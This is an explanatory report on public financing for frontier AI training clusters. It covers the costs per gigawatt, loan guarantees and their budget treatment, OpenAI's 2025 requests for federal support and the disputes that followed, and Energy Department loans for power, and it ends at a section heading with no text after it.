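# Government backstops and public financing for frontier AI training clusters

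## What a training cluster costs and how a state can help pay for it

A frontier training cluster is a group of AI chips linked to work as one machine and large enough to train the most capable AI models of its time. Private companies build most of them. As the price of a cluster has climbed into the tens of billions of dollars, governments in North America, Europe and Asia have started to offer loans, land or part of the purchase price, and some plan to build their own. In the United States, government support became a public dispute in November 2025, after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made remarks about a federal loan guarantee. How much financial risk a government takes on depends on what the cluster costs and who loses money if it fails.

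Governments used to own the most expensive machines. According to *AI Supercomputers*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI, the most expensive cluster in June 2022 was Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, at a reported $200 million. Three years later it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with an estimated $7 billion or more of hardware. Across more than 500 machines, Epoch AI found that hardware costs doubled every year between 2019 and 2025, while industry's share of the computing power rose from about 40 percent to 80 percent. If the doubling continues, the largest machine of 2030 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

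Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. The chips exchange intermediate results throughout, so they need fast links. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* page, Colossus had 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips in one interconnected cluster. Epoch AI defines an AI data center more loosely, as one or more neighboring buildings with a common hardware owner or operator. Those buildings may not share a network, so a government can pay for a very large data center without paying for a training cluster.

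The size that counts as frontier also grows quickly. Epoch AI measures sites in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would give the same peak performance. The record for a single site rose from 100,000 in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI projected 1.1 million for Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which its *AI data centers* page listed as the world's largest site in November 2026. A public machine with 100,000 H100-class chips would have tied the record in September 2024 but would have about a tenth of the leader's computing power at the end of 2026.

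### The price of a gigawatt

The industry measures large sites by the electric power they can draw, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its data center database as of December 2026, gives a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt supplied to the computing equipment. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and the network between them, and $12 billion for the building, the land and the utility works. The cost is about a fifth lower, at around $30 billion, per gigawatt of total site power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Announcements often don't specify which of these two measures they use.

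Other estimates run higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the figure at $44 billion. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said as much as $50 billion, The Information reports. The estimates agree more closely on how the cost is divided than on the total. Foxconn counts 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion, which is 69 percent of its total. Epoch AI puts the share for servers and networking at 68 percent.

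The remaining third is mostly power and cooling equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on estimates by the research firm Bernstein, puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to one-third of all spending, including about 6 percent for generators and turbines and 5 percent for transformers. Applied to Epoch AI's total, that share would use up roughly the whole $12 billion. The two estimates evidently categorize costs differently, but land and the building shell must be a small part of the total. A free site therefore saves little on land and is valuable mainly for what comes with it, such as a large grid connection and permits.

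Chips account for an even larger share of the yearly cost than of the purchase price, because they wear out or become outdated sooner than buildings. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. To recover the purchase price over each asset's life and earn a return on the investment, the owner needs 24 percent of the $26 billion server price each year, or $6.2 billion, and 13 percent of the $12 billion building price, or $1.6 billion. Electricity adds only about $0.6 billion under the model's assumptions about prices and use. In the model, the site buys all its power from the grid; an owner who also builds a power plant would likely pay more at the start. The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the chips lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

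### What the largest companies spend

In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of five companies: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The total of $828 billion would buy almost 22 one-gigawatt clusters at Epoch AI's price, though some of the money goes to other things. Microsoft's Fairwater site, which Epoch AI expected in 2025 to cost more than $100 billion when complete, would use about an eighth of the total.

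The companies can no longer pay for all this from their earnings. Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70 percent a year and cash from operations by 23 percent. At those rates, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in that quarter all five companies on the $828 billion list except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $62 billion over twelve months, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Outside investors have filled the gap so far. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (June 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had already raised $255 billion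 from bonds and new shares that year, more than twice the amount for all of 2025.

The 2026 figures show that some private owners can raise enough money for clusters of the sizes now under construction. For AI developers with short financial records, the claim that a cluster is "beyond private capacity" is far more plausible if it means that lenders charge more than a particular developer can or will pay. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025.

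Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt from private lenders behind Anthropic's program. The largest piece is $34.5 billion for chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the chips, provides a backstop, which is a promise to cover losses or payments if the borrower or tenant cannot. The backstop applies to $30 billion of the debt and has a reported ceiling of $29 billion. Most of the backstopped debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The other $4.5 billion, which is repaid last, pays 8.5 percent. The higher rate reflects both the later repayment and the lack of a backstop, so the backstop is worth at most 2.75 percentage points of interest.

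### The public instruments

A state can take the role Broadcom did, or it can provide its own money, land or purchase orders. These instruments differ mainly in who bears any loss.

| Instrument | What the state does | Who bears the loss if the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Gives money toward the cluster and asks for no repayment | The state loses the grant; owners and lenders lose the rest |
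| Tax credit | Cuts the owner's tax bill by a share of what the owner spends or produces | The state loses the revenue already given up; owners and lenders lose the rest |
| Direct loan | Lends public money at interest | Owners first, then the state for whatever the collateral does not cover |
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay a private lender if the borrower defaults | Owners first, then the state; the lender loses only on any part without a guarantee |
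| Purchase commitment | Promises in advance to buy computing or power, so that the seller can borrow against the promise | The state, if it must pay for computing it does not need; owners and lenders, if the cluster never works |
| Equity | Buys a share of the company or project | The state together with the other owners, before lenders lose anything |
| Cheap land | Sells or leases a site below its market price | The state loses the discount but keeps a leased site; owners and lenders lose what they built |
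| State ownership | Buys the cluster and owns it | The state, in full |

The state's potential gains also depend on the form of support. As a lender or guarantor, it earns at most interest or a fee, however well the cluster does, while as a shareholder it shares in any profit. A grant returns nothing unless the state attaches conditions, such as computing time for universities. Tax relief is the easiest form of support to overlook because no agency pays out money. Epoch AI sets sales tax to zero in its yearly cost model, reasoning that most US states exempt data center equipment. A 6 percent tax on $26 billion of servers would come to about $1.6 billion.

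Lenders may also expect a government to rescue a borrower even though it has not promised to. This expectation, called an implicit guarantee, can lower the borrower's interest rate as a written guarantee does, but the state collects no fee, sets no terms, and records no cost in its budget until the rescue happens.

### A guarantee worked through

The following numbers are illustrative. A company builds a $40 billion cluster, which would have a capacity of slightly more than one gigawatt at Epoch AI's price. Without help, lenders will finance 60 percent of it at 9 percent interest, and shareholders want a 15 percent return on the rest. With a full government guarantee, lenders will finance 80 percent at 5 percent interest. The guarantee therefore raises the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's value that debt finances, from 60 to 80 percent.

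| | Without guarantee | With guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $24 billion at 9% | $32 billion at 5% |
| Equity | $16 billion at 15% | $8 billion at 15% |
| Average cost of capital | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Cost of capital per year | $4.56 billion | $2.80 billion |

The company saves $1.76 billion a year and needs half as much equity. Lower interest on the original $24 billion of debt saves $0.96 billion, and replacing $8 billion of equity that costs 15 percent with debt at 5 percent saves the other $0.80 billion.

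This estimate probably overstates the saving from the guarantee. Shareholders who fund a smaller share of the project carry more risk per dollar and would normally want a return of more than 15 percent. The interest rate might also fall by less than four points. Broadcom's promise lowered the rate by 2.75 points at most, although a government's promise is stronger. The saving would shrink to $1.36 billion a year if either shareholders asked for 20 percent or the rate fell by only 2.75 points.

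The guarantee moves the risk to the taxpayer. Suppose the company has a 20 percent chance of default, and that selling the assets would then recover 40 percent of the $32 billion debt, or $12.8 billion. The state would lose the remaining $19.2 billion. Its expected loss is 0.20 × 0.60 × $32 billion = $3.84 billion before discounting, or 12 percent of the debt. The extra borrowing increases the loss in a default. With the original $24 billion of debt, the same sale would leave a shortfall of $11.2 billion. The additional $8 billion is the equity that the guarantee allowed the owners to leave out.

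How much a sale recovers depends largely on the age of the chips. In Epoch AI's split, about $27 billion of the $40 billion goes to chips and network, and $13 billion goes to everything else. Suppose the assets in the $13 billion share sell for half their cost in a forced sale, the chips lose the same amount of value each year, and the borrower pays only interest for the first three years, so it still owes the full $32 billion. Google assumes in its accounts that servers last six years, as Fitzgerald notes, and Epoch AI's cost model uses three years as its short case.

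| Default at the end of | Recovered, six-year chips | Expected loss | Recovered, three-year chips | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $29.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $24.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Year 2 | $24.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $15.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Year 3 | $20.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $5.1 billion |

If the chips have a three-year life, a default in year three leaves the state $25.5 billion short. A guarantor can reduce this loss by requiring quick repayment. If the borrower repaid the loan in equal parts over five years, it would owe $12.8 billion after three years, and the shortfall would be $6.3 billion. Broadcom's deal has some of this protection, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and each lease payment then reduces the debt. However, the five-year schedule would require the borrower to pay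 $6.4 billion a year in principal, plus interest, while the cluster is new.

Defaults and low resale prices also tend to occur together. An AI company is most likely to stop paying when demand for computing has collapsed, which is also when few buyers want its used chips. An estimate that treats the 20 percent and the 40 percent as independent therefore tends to be too low.

### How the US budget records a guarantee

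A state pays no cash when it signs a loan guarantee, but under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 (FCRA), the US budget records a cost at the start. The agency estimates all the payments it will make and receive over the life of the loan, including fees and recoveries after default, and converts them to a present value using the interest rates on Treasury securities of matching length. The net amount is the credit subsidy cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* explains that this cost can be negative, in which case the budget shows a profit.

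In the illustrative case, assuming any default would come at the end of year three and Treasury securities yield 4 percent, the $3.84 billion has a present value of $3.41 billion. Congress could appropriate that sum, and each billion dollars appropriated would support about $9.4 billion of guaranteed debt. Alternatively, the agency could charge the company a $3.41 billion fee, which would bring the recorded cost to zero.

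The fair-value method gives a higher cost from the same expected cash flows because it adds what a private investor would charge for market risk, the risk that losses come when the whole economy is doing badly. For commercial loans, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) multiplies expected losses by a factor based on what investors charge for that risk. With an illustrative factor of two, the guarantee would cost $6.83 billion, and a fee of $3.41 billion would cover half of it.

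Whether federal credit shows a saving or a cost depends on the accounting method. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* projects $1.9 trillion of new loans and guarantees that year, which would save the government $15.3 billion under the Federal Credit Reform Act (FCRA) method but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value. Most of that $1.9 trillion is mortgages. Loans to businesses are a closer comparison for training clusters, and their estimated cost rises from 0.1 percent of the amount lent ($0.2 billion) under FCRA to 8.4 percent ($19.0 billion) at fair value. The Energy Department's Title 17 program, which lends for power plants and grids, accounts for $7.1 billion of the fair-value cost.

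CBO considers fair value the more comprehensive measure. The National Taxpayers Union, which advocates lower taxes and spending, supports a bill, H.R. 1388, that would make it the official one. Fair value also seems the better guide for a decision about AI clusters, because their losses would probably fall in the same years as a slump in technology shares and tax revenue. The usual objection is that the amount it adds is a price for risk and the Treasury never expects to pay it out in cash, which is a fair point about forecasting the deficit.

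### The arguments for and against public credit

One argument for public support is that a cluster can have spillovers, benefits that reach people who do not pay its owner. The standard example is research that others can build on. Private investors ignore these benefits and so may build too little. A similar argument is that a government may want the machines on its own territory for national security, and the owner's revenue will not reflect what that is worth. Both arguments apply only if the cluster would otherwise not exist, or would exist somewhere else. That is hard to show for the United States as a whole, given $828 billion of spending by five American companies in a single year, and easier for a country that has no cluster of this size. Neither argument favors credit in particular, and a grant with conditions or a purchase of computing time for researchers pays for the public benefit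 more directly.

The argument specific to credit is that private lenders will not take on certain risks, even at a price that would cover them. CBO reasons that federal loans with no cost at fair value should be rare, because a private lender could profitably make the same loans. It allows some exceptions, including markets that are expensive for lenders to enter and debts that a government is better able to collect. Anyone who claims that a guarantee would cost taxpayers nothing and that no private lender would make the loan therefore has to show that an exception of this kind applies.

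It is not obvious that financing is an obstacle to buying chips. Epoch AI concluded from the Anthropic deals that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing, and investors took $4.5 billion of the debt in those deals without a backstop. But this evidence comes from one fast-growing company in a rising market. It dates from August 2026, before the October 30 sell-off, when Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly over the scale of AI spending.

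Opponents of public credit first cite moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. In a second illustrative case, a $40 billion cluster will turn out to be worth either $60 billion or $10 billion, with even odds. Its expected value is $35 billion, so nobody should build it. Leaving interest aside, a lender who puts in $24 billion without a guarantee needs $38 billion back in the good case to break even. The owners could then expect only $11 billion back on their $16 billion, so they would not build. If the government guarantees $32 billion of debt, the owners put in $8 billion and expect $14 billion back, so they build, and taxpayers expect to lose $11 billion. Charging fees and requiring a larger stake from the owners reduce the problem, but they also reduce the help that the company wanted.

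The state must also choose whom to help, and it may choose badly or for political reasons. In the example above, the company with the guarantee pays 7.0 percent for capital, while an equally good rival without one pays 11.4 percent. That gap could decide which of them survives. The National Taxpayers Union's *Protect Taxpayers from Risky Federal Credit Programs with Fair Value Accounting* (2024) objects that credit programs are distorting subsidies and that taxpayers must pay when borrowers default.

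The last common objection is crowding out, since savings that go into guaranteed AI debt are not available to other borrowers. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that borrowing by the technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, even without a federal guarantee. By Epoch AI's count, investment in computing infrastructure was already 1.4 percent of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026. Public guarantees could also displace private guarantors. When Google backed the rent on Lake Mariner, one of the data centers in Anthropic's program, it received rights to acquire shares in the developer, TeraWulf. If a government offered the same support free of charge, developers would have little reason to give Google anything for it.

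## OpenAI's request for federal guarantees in 2025

OpenAI asked the US government several times in 2025 for help with the cost of data centers. The requests became controversial on November 5, when its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said a federal guarantee would make chips cheaper to finance. OpenAI withdrew the remark that night, and within two days Trump administration officials had ruled out a backstop. The government committed no money, so the episode matters mainly for what OpenAI wanted and whether its denials matched its own documents.

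### The submissions of March and May

On March 13, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) the company's proposals for a national AI plan. Most of the document concerns state AI laws, export controls, copyright and government use of AI. In the infrastructure chapter, he argued that data centers need a great deal of capital, particularly when newcomers build them to compete with the largest cloud companies. He endorsed a sovereign wealth fund, "government offtake and guarantees," tax credits, loans and other kinds of credit enhancement (measures that make a borrower safer to lend to), all of which he said the administration had already proposed.

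"Offtake" is the industry's word for a purchase commitment. It is less clear what Lehane meant by "guarantees." He wrote that offtake and guarantees would supply the government with computing and show markets there would be demand for American AI, which sounds more like a promise to buy than a promise to repay a lender. But "credit enhancement" is broad enough to cover loan guarantees.

In a May 7 submission to the Energy Department, Chan Park (2025), OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada, asked for financial help with supercomputer hubs. The department was considering how to use its own land for AI infrastructure, but Park's request also covered hubs off federal land. Park wrote that newer entrants should get electricity prices suited to large and steady users, an immediate tax deduction for the full cost of qualifying property, fast low-interest loans, purchase guarantees and cost-sharing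 agreements.

Park also suggested an "AI Supercomputer loan facility" that would pool money from several federal agencies and programs into senior debt, which a borrower repays first. Projects would sign standard agreements on collateral and on when they could draw the money. Under this plan, the federal government would have lent directly to training clusters and taken a direct lender's share of any loss. Park did not propose a total amount.

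PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI also called for federal loan guarantees in a September white paper, to help AI companies buy US-made chips at scale. The paper is probably *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), an infrastructure blueprint. Such guarantees would apply to chips, the most expensive part of a cluster.

### The letter of October 27

The later dispute centered on a second letter to OSTP, which Lehane (2025) addressed to the office's director, Michael Kratsios. Its main recommendation is a national target of 100 GW of new power capacity a year. Lehane wrote that China added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW. The letter also contains several requests for public money or credit, which would have gone to quite different recipients.

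| Request | Who would receive the support | Part of a training cluster it would help pay for |
|---|---|---|
| A wider tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing | Chip suppliers, makers of grid equipment and AI servers, AI data centers | Possibly all of it |
| Grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees | Manufacturers of metals, semiconductor inputs and grid equipment | None directly; cheaper or faster supply of power equipment |
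| Federal loans and grants for transmission lines | Developers of transmission lines | Power |
| A strategic reserve of raw materials | Domestic producers of copper, aluminum, rare earths and semiconductor materials | None directly |
| A "Classified Stargate" of secure data centers | Government agencies, together with private investors | All of it, but for government use |

Lehane named commercial data centers only in the request for the tax credit. In the next paragraph, he proposed loan guarantees for "manufacturers" that need certainty and capital to expand. His examples were materials whose markets he said China was distorting, such as copper and electrical steel, and grid components such as transformers, switchgear and cables. For the first investments, he pointed to the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government fund production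 it needs for national defense.

The tax credit, formally the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, was potentially worth far more to a data center owner. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives the rate as 35 percent. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, the credit would be worth $13.3 billion per gigawatt if all the spending qualified, and $4.2 billion if only the building, land and utility works did. Lehane did not specify whether the chips inside a data center would count. OpenAI had promised 10 GW and $500 billion of investment under Stargate, its data center program with Oracle and SoftBank, so the credit for that program alone could have reached $175 billion.

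A tax credit could easily cost the government more than a guarantee would. The illustrative guarantee on a $40 billion cluster had an expected loss of $3.84 billion. A 35 percent credit on the same cluster would cost $14 billion, or about $4.4 billion if it excluded the servers and network. The government would give up that revenue even if the project succeeded.

In return, Lehane offered the prospect of growth, citing an internal OpenAI analysis which estimated that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to economic output over three years. The letter does not explain the method. The March submission had offered slightly more, proposing that AI companies be required to provide computing to public universities. Neither document offers the government a share of the profits from subsidized data centers.

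The sites were large enough for frontier training. According to Lehane, the six Stargate sites announced by then had nearly 7 GW of planned capacity, an average of more than a gigawatt each. Whether a given site could train a single frontier model would still depend on how its owner networked the chips.

### Friar's remark and the replies

OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar spoke on Wednesday, November 5, at the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference in California, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025) includes a transcript of her exchange with the interviewer, Sarah Krouse. Friar said that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments. When Krouse asked whether she meant a subsidy, Friar described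 "the guarantee that allows the financing to happen." She said the guarantee would lower the cost of financing and raise the loan-to-value ratio. Krouse asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment. Friar replied, "Exactly," but she also said that nothing was in the works.

A guarantee on chips alone would leave the government with poor collateral. An 80 percent loan against the $26 billion of servers and networking in a one-gigawatt cluster would be $20.8 billion. If the borrower paid only interest and defaulted after three years, equipment with a six-year life would be worth $13 billion, and the government would lose $7.8 billion. The government would lose the full $20.8 billion if the equipment had a three-year life, because it would be worth nothing by then.

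That night Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point," as Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports. She said she had meant that American strength in technology requires both the private sector and the government to play their part.

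David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on Thursday morning in a post quoted in The Blaze's *Trump tech czar slams OpenAI scheme for federal 'backstop' on spending*: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major frontier model companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier to get, and that he did not think anyone had asked for a bailout.

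Sacks was talking about a bailout, which rescues a company after it gets into trouble, while Friar had described a promise that a government makes before the lender hands over any money. The administration addressed her idea more directly on Friday, November 7, when unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a financial backstop was not on the table and that there were no plans to consider one (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Their statement was broader than Sacks's.

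Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a long post on Thursday afternoon. (Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* dates it to "Wednesday, November 6," but November 6 was a Thursday.) "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," Altman wrote, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. He argued that governments should not pick winners, that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix.

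In the same post, Altman put OpenAI's planned infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and its expected annualized revenue at more than $20 billion by the end of 2025. The commitments average about $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue. OpenAI or its suppliers therefore have to raise outside capital, and even a small change in the interest rate has a large effect on OpenAI's costs.

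### Whether the letter contradicts the denial

Critics soon found the October letter on OpenAI's website. In it, ten days before Altman disavowed government guarantees, the company had asked the White House for loan guarantees and for a tax credit that would cover data centers. The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) reports that the AI commentator Gary Marcus and others thought the letter contradicted Altman.

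Altman answered that the proposals would support the whole sector and did not concern guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers. He said OpenAI had talked to the government about loan guarantees for chip factories because the country needs its own supply of chips, and that this was different from guaranteeing "private-benefit datacenter buildouts" (quoted in CiOL, 2025).

The wording of the letter supports Altman. Lehane asked for guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centers, but not for a guarantee on data center debt. The letter does show that OpenAI wanted some public subsidy, but Altman did not deny this, and on November 7 he openly defended the tax credit. Babu, reporting for Reuters, quotes him calling it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" and arguing that rebuilding American industry, from chip factories to turbines and steel, would help many companies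 besides his own.

In his post, Altman described chip factories as the "one area" in which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees, according to the news article *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*. But Lehane's letter had also proposed them for makers of metals and grid equipment. Perhaps Altman was thinking only of conversations with officials and not of written proposals.

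The May submission would have given the critics stronger evidence. In it, Park asked the Energy Department for low-interest loans and purchase guarantees for supercomputer hubs, including hubs on private land, and proposed a special federal facility to make the loans. Altman could correctly reply that neither a direct loan nor a promise to buy computing is a loan guarantee, but the difference between a direct loan and a guaranteed one is small for taxpayers, since the government bears the same loss if the borrower defaults. The September white paper is also hard to reconcile with Altman's distinction between factories and data centers, because the guarantees it reportedly recommended would have helped companies that buy chips and put them in data centers.

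Friar's words also count against Altman's explanation, as reported by The Decoder, that the whole episode was a misunderstanding about public infrastructure. She spoke of a loan-to-value ratio and an "equity portion," which are terms for a borrower's debt on an asset, and a government buying a cluster for itself would not need its own guarantee. The simplest explanation seems to be that OpenAI had been open to most kinds of federal credit for data centers until November, when Altman ruled out one of them. He wrote his sentence in the present tense and could have meant it sincerely that day.

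### A national reserve of computing power

Altman wrote that governments could build and own AI infrastructure, provided that they also received the profits. He thought a "strategic national reserve of computing power" made sense, and PC Gamer quotes him as adding that it should benefit the government, not private companies. He also suggested that the government might buy large amounts of computing power and decide how to use it. According to The Decoder, he saw a role for low-interest public loans in such projects, provided that the public received the gains.

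The financial consequences depend on which option the government chooses. If it buys a cluster outright, it bears the whole cost and risk but can decide what to train on it. A private developer would earn money from such a project only as a contractor, for example by building the site or supplying models.

If the government instead promises to buy computing from a privately owned cluster, the developer can borrow against that promise. Suppose the government agrees to take a quarter of a one-gigawatt site's computing for five years and pay a quarter of the site's yearly cost, which Epoch AI puts at $8.5 billion. The developer would receive about $2.1 billion a year and spend roughly $0.2 billion of it on electricity and other running costs for that share, leaving about $1.9 billion a year to repay debt. At 5 percent interest, five years of those payments would support a loan of about $8.4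 billion, or 22 percent of the purchase price. The lender would rely mainly on the government's credit and much less on the developer's.

This support is weaker than a loan guarantee in one respect. The government normally owes nothing until the computing is available, so a lender could still lose money if construction failed or the chips arrived late. Once the computing is available, the risk moves to the taxpayer. If the market price of computing fell by half in the second year, the government would keep paying the agreed price, about $10.6 billion over the five years, and the developer's lenders would be safe. In return, the government would get computing it could use or perhaps resell.

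Altman's distinction between guaranteeing a private data center and buying computing for public use holds only if the government needs the computing. A contract that an agency signs mainly to reassure lenders, rather than because it has work for the machine, is closer to a guarantee than to an ordinary purchase. Lehane's March submission mentioned both the government's own needs and the signal to markets in a single sentence. The "Classified Stargate" in his October letter has a clearer public use, since he argued that agencies were short of chips for classified work, but he did not explain how the government and private investors would divide costs or ownership.

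### Senator Warren's letters

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, did not accept the denials. In a November 18 letter to Sacks and Kratsios (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she asked whether the administration planned to support OpenAI or other AI companies with loan guarantees, tax credits or an "explicit or implicit backstop," and how taxpayers would share in the benefits. She suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it, which would amount to building up an implicit guarantee.

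Warren's letter said that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its investments in commercial data centers. That reading is doubtful because Lehane had tied the law to raw materials and grid equipment. A better supply of transformers would benefit data centers, but it would also benefit any other large user of electricity.

On the same day, the Brookings Institution, a think tank, published Tom Wheeler's commentary *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (2025). It begins with Friar's original suggestion and her clarification, and the second half of its title is a question about what the public should expect.

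Warren had asked the White House to answer by December 1. It did not reply, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), a release from her office. On January 28, 2026, she wrote to Altman. Warren (2026) pointed out that he had declined a guarantee for OpenAI specifically but had not rejected federal loans and guarantees for the industry. She argued that OpenAI would benefit greatly from an industry-wide program because its commitments were so much larger than its revenue.

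Warren's letter also strengthens this objection by citing a Financial Times report that companies had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for OpenAI, while OpenAI showed comparatively little debt on its own balance sheet. Much of the risk therefore lies with partners such as Oracle and the cloud provider CoreWeave. If the government guaranteed these partners' debts, OpenAI could expect to pay less for computing, and Altman could still say that there was no guarantee for an OpenAI data center.

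Warren's estimate of the shortfall is less convincing. She subtracts OpenAI's total projected revenue for 2028 through 2033, $1.1 trillion, from its $1.4 trillion of commitments to get a gap of up to $300 billion. She leaves out the $30 billion and $60 billion that OpenAI expected for 2026 and 2027, which would reduce the gap to $210 billion. She also treats all revenue as available for infrastructure, although OpenAI must use some of it to pay staff and other bills, so the true gap could well be larger than hers.

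Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for supporting industries and creating jobs, but objected to using them in a way that leaves taxpayers with the risk and executives and investors with the profits. She asked Altman whether OpenAI still stood by the October letter, whether the credit for "AI server production" would cover purchases of data center chips, what conversations the company had held with the government about loan guarantees, and whether it would share any financial gains from public support with taxpayers. She asked for answers by February 13.

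In 2026 OpenAI offered the government shares in the company, which would give taxpayers part of any profit. It also obtained a guarantee from Nvidia, its chip supplier, rather than from the government.

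## Federal loans for the power that data centers use

On November 18, 2025, less than two weeks after ruling out a backstop for AI companies, the Trump administration closed a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear reactor that will help power data centers. The lender was the Energy Department's Office of Energy Dominance Financing (EDF), called the Loan Programs Office until 2025. In its October letter, OpenAI had suggested the office as a source of loans for manufacturers. Over the following year, EDF closed four more loans with some connection to data center demand, bringing the total to about $37.8 billion. That is close to the price Epoch AI gives for a one-gigawatt training cluster, but the loans pay only for power plants, batteries and the grid.

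### How EDF lends

EDF's main legal authority is Title 17 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Section 1703 covers mostly new technologies, while section 1706, which Congress added in 2022, covers ordinary power plants and other energy infrastructure. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 4, 2025, rewrote section 1706, as Power Magazine's *Southern Co. Lands Largest Loan in DOE History* explains. Congress dropped the condition that projects reduce greenhouse gas emissions, moved the deadline for new guarantees to September 30, 2028, and provided $1 billion for credit subsidy costs and administration. It kept the $250 billion cap on loans under the section.

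Congress also made more projects eligible. Before 2025, a project had to replace or reuse closed energy infrastructure, or make operating infrastructure cleaner. Now a project may also increase the output of an operating plant or support "known or forecastable electric supply" that the grid needs to stay reliable. A utility that expects more demand from data centers can therefore borrow for a new gas plant on an empty site.

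The Department of Energy's *Program Guidance for the Title 17 Energy Financing Program* (2026) sets out the terms. EDF can finance up to 80 percent of a project's eligible costs for up to 30 years, though loans have commonly covered 40 to 60 percent. The lender is usually the Federal Financing Bank, an arm of the Treasury, and the Energy Department guarantees the whole loan, so for taxpayers it is in effect a direct loan. The borrower pays the Treasury yield for the same maturity, plus three-eighths of a percentage point and a charge for its credit risk. If a private bank lends instead, EDF can guarantee at most 90 percent of the loan.

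Applicants can be utilities, independent power producers, manufacturers or project developers. They must put in significant equity and show a reasonable prospect of repayment, and the project cannot benefit from other federal grants or loans. Only utilities that recover their cost of capital through retail electric rates must pass the financial benefit on to their customers or local communities. Constellation, which owns the reactor in the $1 billion deal, sells power at market prices, so it can probably keep the saving.

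EDF had more than $289 billion of loan authority available in January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects* (2026). By August it had about $250 billion, according to a talk by Jeffrey McClure, a senior adviser to the office, reported in Egan's *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects Favored by Trump* (2026). The $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia and Alabama that EDF closed in February would explain most of the drop. McClure said the office was asking Congress for more loan authority.

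Congress set aside only $1 billion for losses, which would cover an average credit subsidy cost of at most 0.4 percent if EDF lent the full $250 billion under section 1706. The illustrative guarantee on a $40 billion cluster had a cost of 10.7 percent. EDF therefore has to lend mostly to strong borrowers, such as large utilities, or make weaker ones pay the subsidy cost themselves.

### Whether EDF can lend for data centers or chips

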